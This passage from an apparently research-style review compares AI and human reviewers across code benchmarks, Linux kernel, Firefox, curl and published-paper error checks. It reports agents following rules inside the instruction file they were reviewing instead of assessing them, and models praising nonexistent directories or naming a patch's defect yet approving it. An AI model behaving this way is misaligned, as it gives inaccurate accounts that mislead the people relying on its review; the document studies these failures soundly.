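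Removing only 1.3% of concerns also suggests a lenient standard. Scientists who judged criticisms of *Nature*-family papers rejected about 8% of those from even the best human reviewers. Some of the 1,912 concerns are probably preferences that a second maintainer would not share.

### Benchmarks built from human comments on code

Models usually score much higher when they are graded against human comments on ordinary code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces c-CRAB, which scores reviews with tests instead of matching their comments to human ones. For each human comment, a language model wrote a test that failed on the code under review and passed once the author had fixed the problem. The tool being evaluated then reviewed the original code, a coding agent revised the code using only that review, and the researchers ran the test on the result. A pass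 meant the tool's review had led to the change the human reviewer wanted.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% |
| All four together | | 41.5% |

Together, the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. They would have passed about 69% if their successes had been independent, so they tended to find and miss the same human concerns. This fits the earlier evidence that models resemble one another more than they resemble people.

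The tests can fail a model that finds the same flaw as the human reviewer but suggests a different fix. In one project, a human reviewer objected that a database field could hold only 200 characters and asked for a type with no such limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested raising it to 400. It failed because the test checked for the type the human had named.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) had eight models review 100 pull requests and used another language model to match their comments to those of human reviewers. None of the eight found more than 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. Most of the eight, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now far behind the leading models. Yang and colleagues also cite a score of 73% to 77% for the best tool on another benchmark, Code Review Bench.

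### Why the scores on ordinary code are higher

Yang and colleagues attribute their low figures to having nothing to check an instruction against. A reviewer can run code, or at least work out what it would do with a given input, and compare the result with what the program should do. No similar check can show whether a project should have a rule about how agents write tests, because that depends on what the maintainers want, which they may never have written down.

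c-CRAB provides some support for this. Of its 234 tests, 42 run the code and check its behaviour, while the others inspect the source text, for instance to check whether a function has the right name. All four tools did better on the tests that run the code. Codex, for example, passed 38.1% of these and 16.1% of the others. The tools also did well on comments about robustness and correctness, and badly on those about design and documentation, which often depend on a project's own conventions. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a particular method of detecting the Colab programming environment because the rest of the project already used that method.

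But this can't explain the whole difference. On the instruction files, the agents found less than 5% of the concerns about correctness, although many were about commands or facts they could have checked in the repository. They did worse on whether content belonged in the file, but for the better agents only by a factor of about two, while the gap between the two studies is closer to a factor of ten.

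Much of the rest probably comes from how the researchers chose the comments. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments and kept 234. They dropped any that did not describe a verifiable problem, any for which they could not produce a working test, and any that a coding agent could not resolve even when given the human comment. Few objections that a rule should not exist would have survived this filter. The 97 tests that at least one tool passed represent only 7% of the original comments. That figure is a lower bound, since nobody ran the tools against the removed comments, and many of those were thanks or questions. Still, it shows how much a benchmark's score depends on which human comments it keeps.

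The agents in the instruction-file test had other disadvantages. They ran the products' standard review commands, which are designed mainly for code. They also loaded the file under review as instructions, and in several cases followed its rules instead of assessing them. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters. About half of the pull requests with a human reviewer and a comment on the instruction file (446 of 857) also had an AI reviewer, so people may have left out points that a model had already made. Those points would then be missing from the answer key.

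Scores can be low on ordinary code too. Maddila and colleagues tested two systems on 208 changes with problems that human reviewers at Meta had pointed out. Meta's existing AI reviewer found 3.3% of the human comments and a newer system found 9.7%, even though the researchers had kept only comments that could be made from the changed lines alone. By contrast, in the experiment on 1,000 pull requests described earlier, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. That experiment used a newer model and counted only bugs, not everything a reviewer might ask for.

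Scores on code range from 3% to 80%, so comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of file type. A fairer test would test the same agents on human comments about code and about instructions from the same pull requests. The material for this exists, since 69% of the pull requests that Yang and colleagues collected also changed other files, mostly code.

### What a list of human comments leaves out

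Zhang and colleagues give human reviewers a score of 100% on c-CRAB and describe a clear gap between people and tools. The human score is 100% by design, because the tests come from those reviewers' own comments. Like PeerReview Bench, these benchmarks don't score a second human reviewer, so they can't show whether a model agrees with a human reviewer less than another human would.

The lists are also short. c-CRAB has 1.3 human comments per pull request, and a tool gets no credit for a real bug that the human reviewer overlooked. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful, far more than one would expect from the test results. Kumar puts comments that are factually correct but match no human comment in a separate category, and does not count them as false alarms.

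*AACR-Bench* (2026) combines human comments with comments written by models, all checked by experts. It contains 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests, or about 7.5 each. Including the model-written comments gives models credit for finding some of the flaws that people missed. It may also favour models that resemble those that wrote the comments, and the benchmark still omits flaws that both people and models overlooked.

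Even a very long list of bugs found by humans can omit real ones, which makes a tool's correct findings look like false alarms. Paina and colleagues compared models' findings with 18 months of maintainers' fixes and estimated how many more of the existing bugs maintainers would fix later. They concluded that a tool that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix over five to ten years would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%, because nobody would have fixed the rest yet.

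Reviewers can also be tested against known bugs instead of human comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took 174 bugs that developers had reported and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. The best systems found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although language-model judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A high share of useful comments is therefore no evidence that a reviewer catches the bugs that matter. A reviewer's comments can also be correct even if few of them match human comments.

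### What a tool is set to report

The comments in these records also depend on what a product's makers want it to report. Zhong and colleagues found that 99% of comments by Cursor, a coding tool, concerned defects, compared with 40% for agents overall and 20% for Claude Code. These products can run on similar models, so the difference probably comes more from their instructions than from what the models can detect. A company that doesn't want to annoy developers may tell its reviewer to report only likely bugs, which would make the reviewer seem unable to detect bad documentation.

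The two systems at Meta are a clearer case because both used Claude Opus 4.5. The newer one followed instructions to focus on correctness, security and performance, and it checked each proposed comment before reporting it. It found about three times as many of the human reviewers' points as the older one. Neither result measures the most the model could find.

The instruction-file test reduces this problem because the researchers asked each agent for a review and supplied the whole repository. But they ran each product only once, with its ordinary review command, and didn't ask the agents directly whether the file was missing anything or whether each rule was needed. In the experiments with papers, adding one instruction to verify the work nearly doubled the share of errors that two models detected.

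### Adoption as a sign of validity

An author who rejects a suggestion may still agree with the criticism behind it. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of 383 agent suggestions to find out why authors had not adopted them.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
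| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching edit exists | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another style or design | 10.2% |

In at least 35% of these cases, the developer fixed the problem differently or said they had fixed it, which suggests that the agent had found a real problem. However, the sample covers only suggestions that somebody replied to. More than 85% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment, and nobody knows how many of those comments were wrong and how many went unread.

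Human comments have advantages unrelated to their accuracy. A human reviewer can often withhold approval until the author responds, while an author can usually ignore an agent without consequence. Agents that run automatically also comment on changes that the project later abandons, and those suggestions can never count as adopted. The form of a comment also matters. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) describes a study of over 22,000 AI comments in which those with concrete code suggestions were more likely to lead to changes.

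Code authors also leave real bugs unfixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that models reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some of these bugs may affect almost nobody, in which case ignoring them is reasonable.

The opposite error is to record a flaw as repaired when it was not. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. After a reviewer points this out, the author reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without changing what the function does. The next edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit fixes the function completely, and a fourth, in a different part of the program, lets zero through again. Someone who checked only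 whether the commented line had changed would have recorded the problem as solved after the first edit.

In Alenezi's test on small artificial programs, a rule of this kind wrongly marked a problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. The test did not measure how often this happens in real projects, but it is a reason to distrust simple resolution rates, such as the 73.8% of automated comments that the appliance maker Beko reported as resolved. That figure is more than four times the adoption rate for agents on GitHub, perhaps partly because closing a comment is easier than changing the code. Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the new code with the suggestion, though a match shows only that the author accepted the edit, not that the original code was wrong.

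## Flaws that models found after human reviewers had approved the work

Records of real code reviews show which comments authors acted on, but not which flaws reviewers missed. To find missed flaws, researchers and software projects take work that people have already approved, have a model search it for flaws, and ask people to check what it reports. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT answers that contractors had rated "flawless". Others have since done the same with the Linux kernel, the Firefox browser, the file-transfer program curl and 2,500 published AI papers.

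Each confirmed find is a flaw that the model caught and the human reviewers missed. We can't tell from these finds whether the model would also have caught the flaws that reviewers found, because authors fixed those before approval. A model could find hundreds of bugs in approved code and still miss the kinds that reviewers routinely catch. Without a count of the flaws reviewers caught, researchers also can't use capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two sets of finds.

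A reviewer who "missed" a flaw may have read the faulty line and seen nothing wrong, skipped it, or noticed the problem and let it go. Some flaws appear only after approval, when a later change elsewhere breaks code that used to work.

### Bugs that Linux reviewers let through

Linux kernel developers email proposed changes to public mailing lists, where maintainers review them. A later bug fix often carries a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that introduced the bug. Together, these tags list bugs that got past review.

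A team at Google used the list to test Sashiko, a review system for kernel changes. Gushchin (2026) reports in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin attributes the improvement to better models, better instructions and changes to the order of the review. Sashiko checks logic, memory use, security and other matters in separate passes, then merges the findings and tries to discard the false ones.

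This test can't show whether Sashiko's overall recall is higher than that of human reviewers, because it includes only bugs that they missed. The project's own page, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, describes Sashiko's performance as in some sense "already above the human level" because the reviewers found none of these bugs, but that comparison leaves out every bug they caught. If they had caught another 4,000 bugs before approval, they would have found 80% of the total of 5,000. Sashiko would have found 2,650 if it found 53% of both groups. Its overall recall may well be higher than 53%, because in the experiment on 1,000 pull requests described earlier, models did better on the bugs that people had caught.

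The list of bugs did not come from Sashiko, so it could include bugs that both Sashiko and the human reviewers missed, and about 470 of the 1,000 were missed by both. Gushchin points out that many bugs on the list, including performance problems and tricky build failures, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

### What kernel maintainers made of the reports

Sashiko also reviews new changes while people are still reviewing them. These reviews show how often its reports are right, but many of the bugs it finds can't yet be counted as ones that people missed. According to the project page, the false-alarm rate is "well within 20% range", based on a limited manual check, and most of the false alarms are debatable cases.

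Kernel maintainers disagree sharply about how many of Sashiko's findings are true. In a May 2026 email thread that began with *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), Kozlowski estimated that 80–90% were false. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of those he had seen were true, and that many were bugs in changes that human reviewers had already endorsed. Both figures were rough impressions, and the two may have been looking at different parts of the kernel.

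They may also have been counting different things. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) describes an earlier dispute in which the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. If each review made three comments, and 60% of reviews contained exactly one correct comment and the rest contained none, only 20% of the comments would be correct.

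Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, tracked the responses to Sashiko's emails over one month. Maintainers answered 21.2% of the emails and confirmed a bug in response to 9.3% of all the emails, or about 44% of those they answered. Wu and colleagues also cite a finding that 55% of all kernel patches received no response over the past year, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of a false alarm.

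The researchers then took 100 recent reviews in which Sashiko had reported a problem and tried to write a program to trigger each bug. They succeeded for 49 and sent the programs to the maintainers, who responded to 35 and confirmed 34. At least a third of the 100 reviews described a real bug, far more than the 9.3% that maintainers had confirmed from text alone. The other 66 remain uncertain, partly because failing to trigger a bug does not show that it is absent.

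### Old bugs in Firefox

Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug, but an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash a bug causes and generally does not test whether an attacker could exploit it.

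Two of the bugs it describes were 15 and 20 years old. Nobody had found and fixed them in that time, but that doesn't prove that many people had read the code closely.

Mozilla's first experiments, with older models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. In the newer system, the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and discards those it can't reproduce. Mozilla does not say how many the system discarded. This filter keeps false alarms away from the engineers, but it may also remove real flaws that are hard to demonstrate with a test.

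In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It gives an approximate breakdown by source:

| How the bug came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models | about 37 |
| Other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

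The other internal methods include fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Mozilla writes that it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. This claim is about kinds of bug, so the model could still miss individual bugs of every kind. The 78 or so bugs in the last two rows might include some that people found and the model missed, but they are not a count of such bugs, because Mozilla had directed its searches at selected parts of the code and some of the outside reporters may have used models themselves.

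### From worthless reports to useful ones at curl

curl is a much smaller program than Firefox, with about 176,000 lines of code, but billions of devices use it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI bug reports for years and was at first one of their harshest critics. In May 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg said that the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. Many of the reports described vulnerabilities and functions that did not exist. According to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, fewer than one report in twenty was useful by the time curl stopped paying rewards for them.

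Better reports began to arrive in the autumn of 2025, when Joshua Rogers sent the curl project a long list of possible problems found with AI-assisted tools. Most of the real ones were small bugs. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison counted 49 completed changes that came from the list. Stenberg told etn.se that the new tools seemed to find problems that no established tool detected.

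By May 2026, three AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, recounts. Probably a dozen or more of these were for vulnerabilities. Somebody with access to Mythos then scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of them, of low severity. Later that year, Stenberg went through 45 findings from another AI tool in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

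| Findings reported as vulnerabilities | Mythos | OSS-Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

OSS-Scanner's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as valid findings and 91% if all real bugs count. One of its four mistakes could have done harm, because the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability described in the finding. The three false alarms from Mythos concerned limitations that curl's documentation already described. Mythos's report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

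Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not noticeably better than earlier tools, though those tools had already removed many of the easier bugs. Mythos found one vulnerability, but by 12 June, five weeks after its report, curl had 18 waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email. Most were presumably in the code that Mythos had scanned. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22 for the October release, one of them rather significant. These totals do not separate flaws found by people from those found by models, but they show that a single scan is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

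### Mistakes in published AI papers

Published papers have also passed human review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) searched for mistakes in 2,500 papers drawn at random from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. GPT-5 listed each paper's objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a faulty proof step or a number that differed between the text and a table. In a second pass, GPT-5 rechecked the list and removed likely false alarms. The instructions excluded matters of judgement, including novelty, writing quality and experimental design.

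The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed that 263, or 83.2%, were real. They judged 177 of these minor and 86 substantive, meaning that they could affect a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader.

The researchers chose the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, so the sample was not typical. The judges had also built the checker. Their involvement is less of a problem than it would be for judgements of significance, because many of the mistakes have a definite answer that anyone with the right training can verify.

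Most false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign from a correct formula, and the checker reported the result as a mistake.

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of these mistakes. For each kind of mistake, the table shows its share of the mistakes the checker reported in the published papers, along with the checker's recall for that kind. The last column divides each share by the recall for that kind and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

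| Kind of mistake | Share of reported mistakes | Recall on planted mistakes | Share after adjusting for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and formulas | 54.0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% | 35% |
| Tables and figures | 9.3% | 61.9% | 9% |
| Cross-references | 5.3% | 53.8% | 6% |

Mathematical mistakes still dominate after the adjustment. The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 90 planted mistakes and ignores differences in false alarms. The instructions also contributed to this pattern, because they told the checker to ignore weak experiments and unclear writing, which left mostly mathematical and factual mistakes to report.

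Some of the mathematical mistakes were serious. In one paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, a theorem was false as stated, and the human checker constructed a counterexample. A third paper contained the false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. A matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is at least 0 for every vector *x*. The matrices *A*, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and *B*, with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4), are both positive semidefinite, but for *x* = (1, 1), *x*ᵀ*ABx* = 1 − 2 = −1.

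Bianchi and colleagues did not compare the mistakes with the papers' original reviews. Reviewers may have pointed out some that the authors then left unfixed, or seen a wrong cross-reference and thought it too trivial to mention. Authors may also have introduced some mistakes while revising after review. All 263 confirmed mistakes were in the published papers, but it is unknown how many of them the reviewers missed.

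### A different ability or more effort?

Models might have found these flaws because they can notice kinds of flaw that people can't, or because they read more material more thoroughly. If people can't notice these kinds of flaw, a skilled person would still miss them after spending weeks on the same file, and some would be of kinds that people have never reported. If the models were only more thorough, that person would find the flaws, which would be of familiar kinds in places where few people had looked carefully.

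Most of the evidence suggests that human reviewers missed these flaws because of limited effort rather than limited ability. Mozilla states that it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It says that such researchers are few and that their method, reasoning through the source code, is slow. The mistakes in AI papers were also of familiar kinds, and a trained reader can check the matrix example in a minute. Several of the serious ones were in appendices, where a busy reviewer is least likely to follow every line.

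The curl scan fits this explanation too. Mythos found no flaws in the parts of the program that people and other tools had examined most. A model that reviewed code in a wholly different way from them might have found flaws even there, though those parts may have had none left.

A flaw that is easy to understand once someone points it out may still have been very hard to find. Mozilla's engineers judged the bugs after seeing them, each with a working test, and hindsight probably made them look easier to find. The engineers also considered whether an elite researcher could have found the bugs. Some depended on interactions between distant parts of the browser, and an ordinary reviewer might not have found those even with unlimited time.

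Models' tirelessness alone can't explain the results either. GPT-4 could read code without tiring, just as Mythos Preview can, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical for Mozilla. Sashiko's recall rose by about 20 percentage points in a couple of months, partly because of better models. Tireless reading produces many real finds only when a model can recognise the flaws and reject most of its own false alarms.

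The strongest argument that models and human reviewers differ in ability is the models' breadth of knowledge. One AI paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. GPT-5 caught this without a search tool, so it must have learned the figure in training. Stenberg also says that AI tools can draw on details of other software that curl uses, and can check code for platforms on which the project can't run its usual analysers. Each of these facts would be familiar to some specialist, but a single reviewer is unlikely to know them all.

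The direct way to test whether people could find these flaws would be to give skilled people the same material and enough time to search it thoroughly. None of these projects did that, and it would be expensive. Bianchi and colleagues spent less than $0.50 per paper on their checker, while the scientists who judged reviews of *Nature*-family papers needed over four hours for each assessment. So even if people could find nearly all of these flaws, few journals or software projects could pay them to look.

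## False alarms and characteristic misses

The scientists who rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers could also comment on a model's review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues sorted by hand the 392 comments that named a specific strength or weakness. These comments show what kinds of mistakes led to the models' incorrect or unhelpful criticisms.

### What scientists disliked in model reviews

Of these comments, 260 described weaknesses:

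| Weakness in the model's review | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignores what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands too much, or asks for work outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Calls something missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeats what the other models wrote | 28 |
| Is vague, wordy or without a recommendation | 24 |
| Nitpicks | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Relies on evidence published after the manuscript | 9 |
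| Other | 33 |

In their complaints about norms and excessive demands, the scientists objected that the issue the model raised did not matter, or that the authors could do nothing about it. Most of these complaints do not concern false alarms in the strict sense, because the issue was usually real.

GPT-5.2 misjudged a field's norms when it reviewed a particle-physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. The authors had fitted a curve to their data and taken some of the curve's parameters from simulations. GPT-5.2 complained that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the authors had not listed those values or released the full statistical model. The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the information was absent but called the request for it irrelevant. The collaboration customarily releases such material only in exceptional cases, for example to help theorists.

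Reviewing an ecology paper, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised statistical models whose main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist replied that 36% was impressive, given how hard ecology is.

In some of these cases, the model may have been right and the field wrong. One scientist conceded that a practice a model criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. Another defended a machine learning paper by saying that the field no longer cares much about statistical rigour. Reviewers who share a field's habits are unlikely to object to them, so an outsider's complaint can be useful even if specialists find it naive.

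Excessive demands can also start from a correct observation. One brain-imaging paper used maps of gene activity from healthy donors to help explain brain changes in patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that these conditions may alter gene activity, so maps from healthy donors might not apply. The scientist called this accurate but unconstructive because the authors could not realistically fix it. No equivalent maps of patients' brains exist, so they could only have acknowledged the limitation.

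The air-quality case is a genuine false alarm. The paper projected future deaths from fine-particle pollution in China, using climate models that tend to underestimate such pollution in heavily polluted regions. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the paper did not correct for this bias, but Equation 5 adjusts the modelled pollution to match observations from 2012 to 2017, and several lines of text explain how. Because the bias is real, an editor who knew about it but had not read the methods closely would probably have believed the criticism.

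Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame such errors on limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises the material and loses details. They did not test this explanation, and some cases have other causes. Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a brain-scanner paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because that part of the text had no subheading. In another case, the scientist suspected that the methods section had never reached the model. In a third, GPT-5.2 flagged data files as missing. One scientist found them in the download, but another found that the copies supplied for the study were empty.

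The numbers in the table are counts of comments, not errors, and scientists did not have to comment on every mistake. One scientist wrote the same paragraph about all three models, which counts as three comments.

### What models check and people often skip

The scientists' praise went mostly to laborious checks of statistics, methods and submitted code.

The most serious finding from code came from a paper on a wireless health-monitoring patch. The authors claimed that the patch could measure movement 800 times a second, the minimum needed to detect the vibrations they reported, which reached 400 cycles per second. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a half-second pause in the main loop of the device's program, which limits the patch to about two measurements a second. The scientist who checked this also found a note from the authors in the code, where they explained that the delay kept the connection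 from clogging. If this was the program they used, the patch can't have sent the published data wirelessly. The scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

Human and model reviewers can build on each other's criticisms, as they did with a study comparing deaths during heatwaves before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Claude Opus 4.5 warned that about a dozen heatwaves in one period and ten in the other might be too few for the study's statistical test. The scientist agreed and added a more serious objection, that the test treated regions affected by the same heatwave as independent observations. The scientist said the human reviewers had missed the problem.

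These comments probably exaggerate how much models differ from people, because the survey asked scientists to name points that only one reviewer had raised. Reading code also introduces mistakes. In nine of the comments on weaknesses, scientists complained that a model had made too much of small mismatches between the code and the paper.

### How human reviewers go wrong

Kim, Yoon and colleagues say that people do not share the models' weaknesses, but their published count covers only comments about models. Studies of human reviews have found several of the same mistakes.

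Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had 40 experienced language-processing researchers mark the deficient sentences in human and model-written reviews. A sentence was deficient if it misread the paper, gave no constructive feedback, was too subjective or emotional, or criticised the paper without evidence. Their example of the last fault is "This work misses some related work", which does not name the missing work. The human reviews covered 100 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and an early Claude Opus reviewed 20 of them.

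The researchers marked 6.3% of the sentences in human reviews as deficient, and 14.0% of those in model reviews. The models are long out of date, so the second figure is mainly of historical interest. The types of error are more useful. Du and colleagues report each type as a share of the deficient sentences, and multiplying by the overall rates gives its frequency:

| Error, per 1,000 sentences | Human reviews | Model reviews |
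|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the paper | 14 | 14 |
| Overlooks something the paper states | 12 | 8 |
| Shows a lack of expertise | 11 | 9 |
| Asks for work outside the paper's scope | 3 | 43 |
| Is superficial | 2 | 13 |

Human reviewers misunderstood papers about as often as these early models did, and overlooked stated information slightly more often. Du and colleagues conclude that the models made significantly fewer inexpert statements, but counting errors per sentence removes most of that difference. The largest difference is in requests for work outside the paper's scope. Such requests were still the second most common complaint about the newer models in the *Nature*-family study.

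Human reviews had a higher rate of deficient sentences for rejected papers (7.4%) than for accepted ones (5.3%), while model reviews had a higher rate for accepted papers (17.7%) than for rejected ones (10.1%). Du and colleagues suggest that people who want to reject a paper list many weaknesses to justify it, whereas the models criticised good and bad papers alike and so were wrong more often about the good ones. This is an interpretation, and the model figures come from only ten papers in each group.

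Later studies confirm that people often misread papers. For *ReviewScore* (2025), experts checked individual points in ICLR reviews against the papers. The papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions, and 15.2% of the weaknesses the reviewers named were wrong or rested on a false premise. That 15.2% falls between the error rates of the best and worst human reviewers in the *Nature*-family study (about 8% and 21%), though the two studies' standards were not identical.

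Human reviewers also often say a paper lacks something it contains. Current models may make this mistake less often than people do. In King and Worthington's study, statements in human reviews conflicted with the manuscript about three times as often as statements by Claude Opus 4.8.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorts 50 disputes between reviewers and authors into three types. In some, the reviewer had misunderstood the paper's main idea, for instance by taking its contribution for a minor reuse of existing components. In others, the reviewer had overlooked a formula, setting or result that was in the paper. The rest came from mistaken assumptions or bias. One reviewer questioned a paper's novelty by confidently claiming that its theorems followed from "standard techniques" in specific earlier papers. *CoCoReviewBench* calls this kind of error hallucinated, a term usually used for models' errors.

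Disputes reveal only some of reviewers' errors because, as Du and colleagues point out, authors sometimes go along with mistaken criticism to please the reviewer.

People also skip material. Yang and colleagues studied pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents. Most of these requests also changed other files. Reviewers commented on the instruction file in 411 of the 882 requests reviewed only by people (47%) and in 337 of the 484 reviewed only by models (70%). The projects were not the same, which could explain part of the gap. But a tool that goes through every changed file is probably less likely to skip one that looks unimportant.

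### Confidently wrong comments on code

When the agents in the instruction-file study missed a human reviewer's point, they sometimes made a false or contrary statement about the same issue. Yang and colleagues describe three cases they checked by hand but do not estimate how common such errors are.

A human reviewer pointed out that an instruction file for Microsoft's Azure software mentioned an old directory, `services/`, that did not exist. OpenCode had the whole repository and could have checked, but it praised the file for using the correct folder structure instead of the old directory. It seems to have accepted the file's description as fact. Praising a flaw is worse than not mentioning it, because the praise may persuade a person not to check. None of the three agents found any of the 38 invented details that human reviewers had caught in such files.

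In another case, a developer changing an NVIDIA project had decided to focus on Python 3.12 and ignore graphics processors for now. Codex recommended keeping support for Python 3.10 and adding an installation source for graphics processors. Both suggestions might suit a project with other priorities. Codex was given the pull request's title, description and code, but if the developer explained these decisions only in the later discussion, Codex had no access to them.

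In the last case, a file listed Java 21 as the latest long-term support version of Java. A human reviewer confirmed that this was correct. Codex and Claude Code, which run on models from different companies, both said it was Java 25 and told the author to update the file. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication that two model families converged on.

However, Java 25 is a real long-term support version, released in September 2025. The human reviewer presumably read the file before then, and the researchers ran the agents on it later, so the models probably applied newer knowledge to an older file. The scientists in the *Nature*-family study made the same complaint in nine comments. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 used a 2024 study to criticise claims in a 2022 paper. Such errors should be less common when models review new work. But agreement between two models is still weak evidence, because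 both may have learned the same fact and misapplied it in the same way.

### Bugs that models described and then approved

A reviewer can also find a flaw and fail to act on it. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Every patch passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could read the project, run code and write their own tests. The researchers told them to reject a patch only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

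Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. The table shows the share of the 55 wrong patches that each model accepted.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Across all settings, the models accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews. In 111 of those 290, they named the defect that made the patch wrong but accepted it anyway. In another 146 reviews, they named the defect and rejected the patch. The models therefore named the defect in 52% of all reviews, but did so and rejected the patch in only 29%. The 111 reviews are misses for a project that automatically merges code the model approves, but useful warnings for a person who reads the comments.

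The models may have had good reason to approve some of these patches. In a separate analysis, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, judged that for 32 of the 55 patches, the original bug report did not require the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. It judged that the report clearly required this behaviour for only six. In its reviews at medium and high effort, Opus accepted just one of those six.

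When the models raised false alarms, they usually described something real but misjudged its importance, as in the particle-physics review. They rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews. In 18 of the 27, the reviewer had found a real defect that was also in Django's official fix, and in five it had found a real defect outside the scope of the bug report. Only one rejection clearly rested on a defect that did not exist. But language models did all of this classification, and no person checked it, so the classifiers may have shared the reviewers' mistakes.

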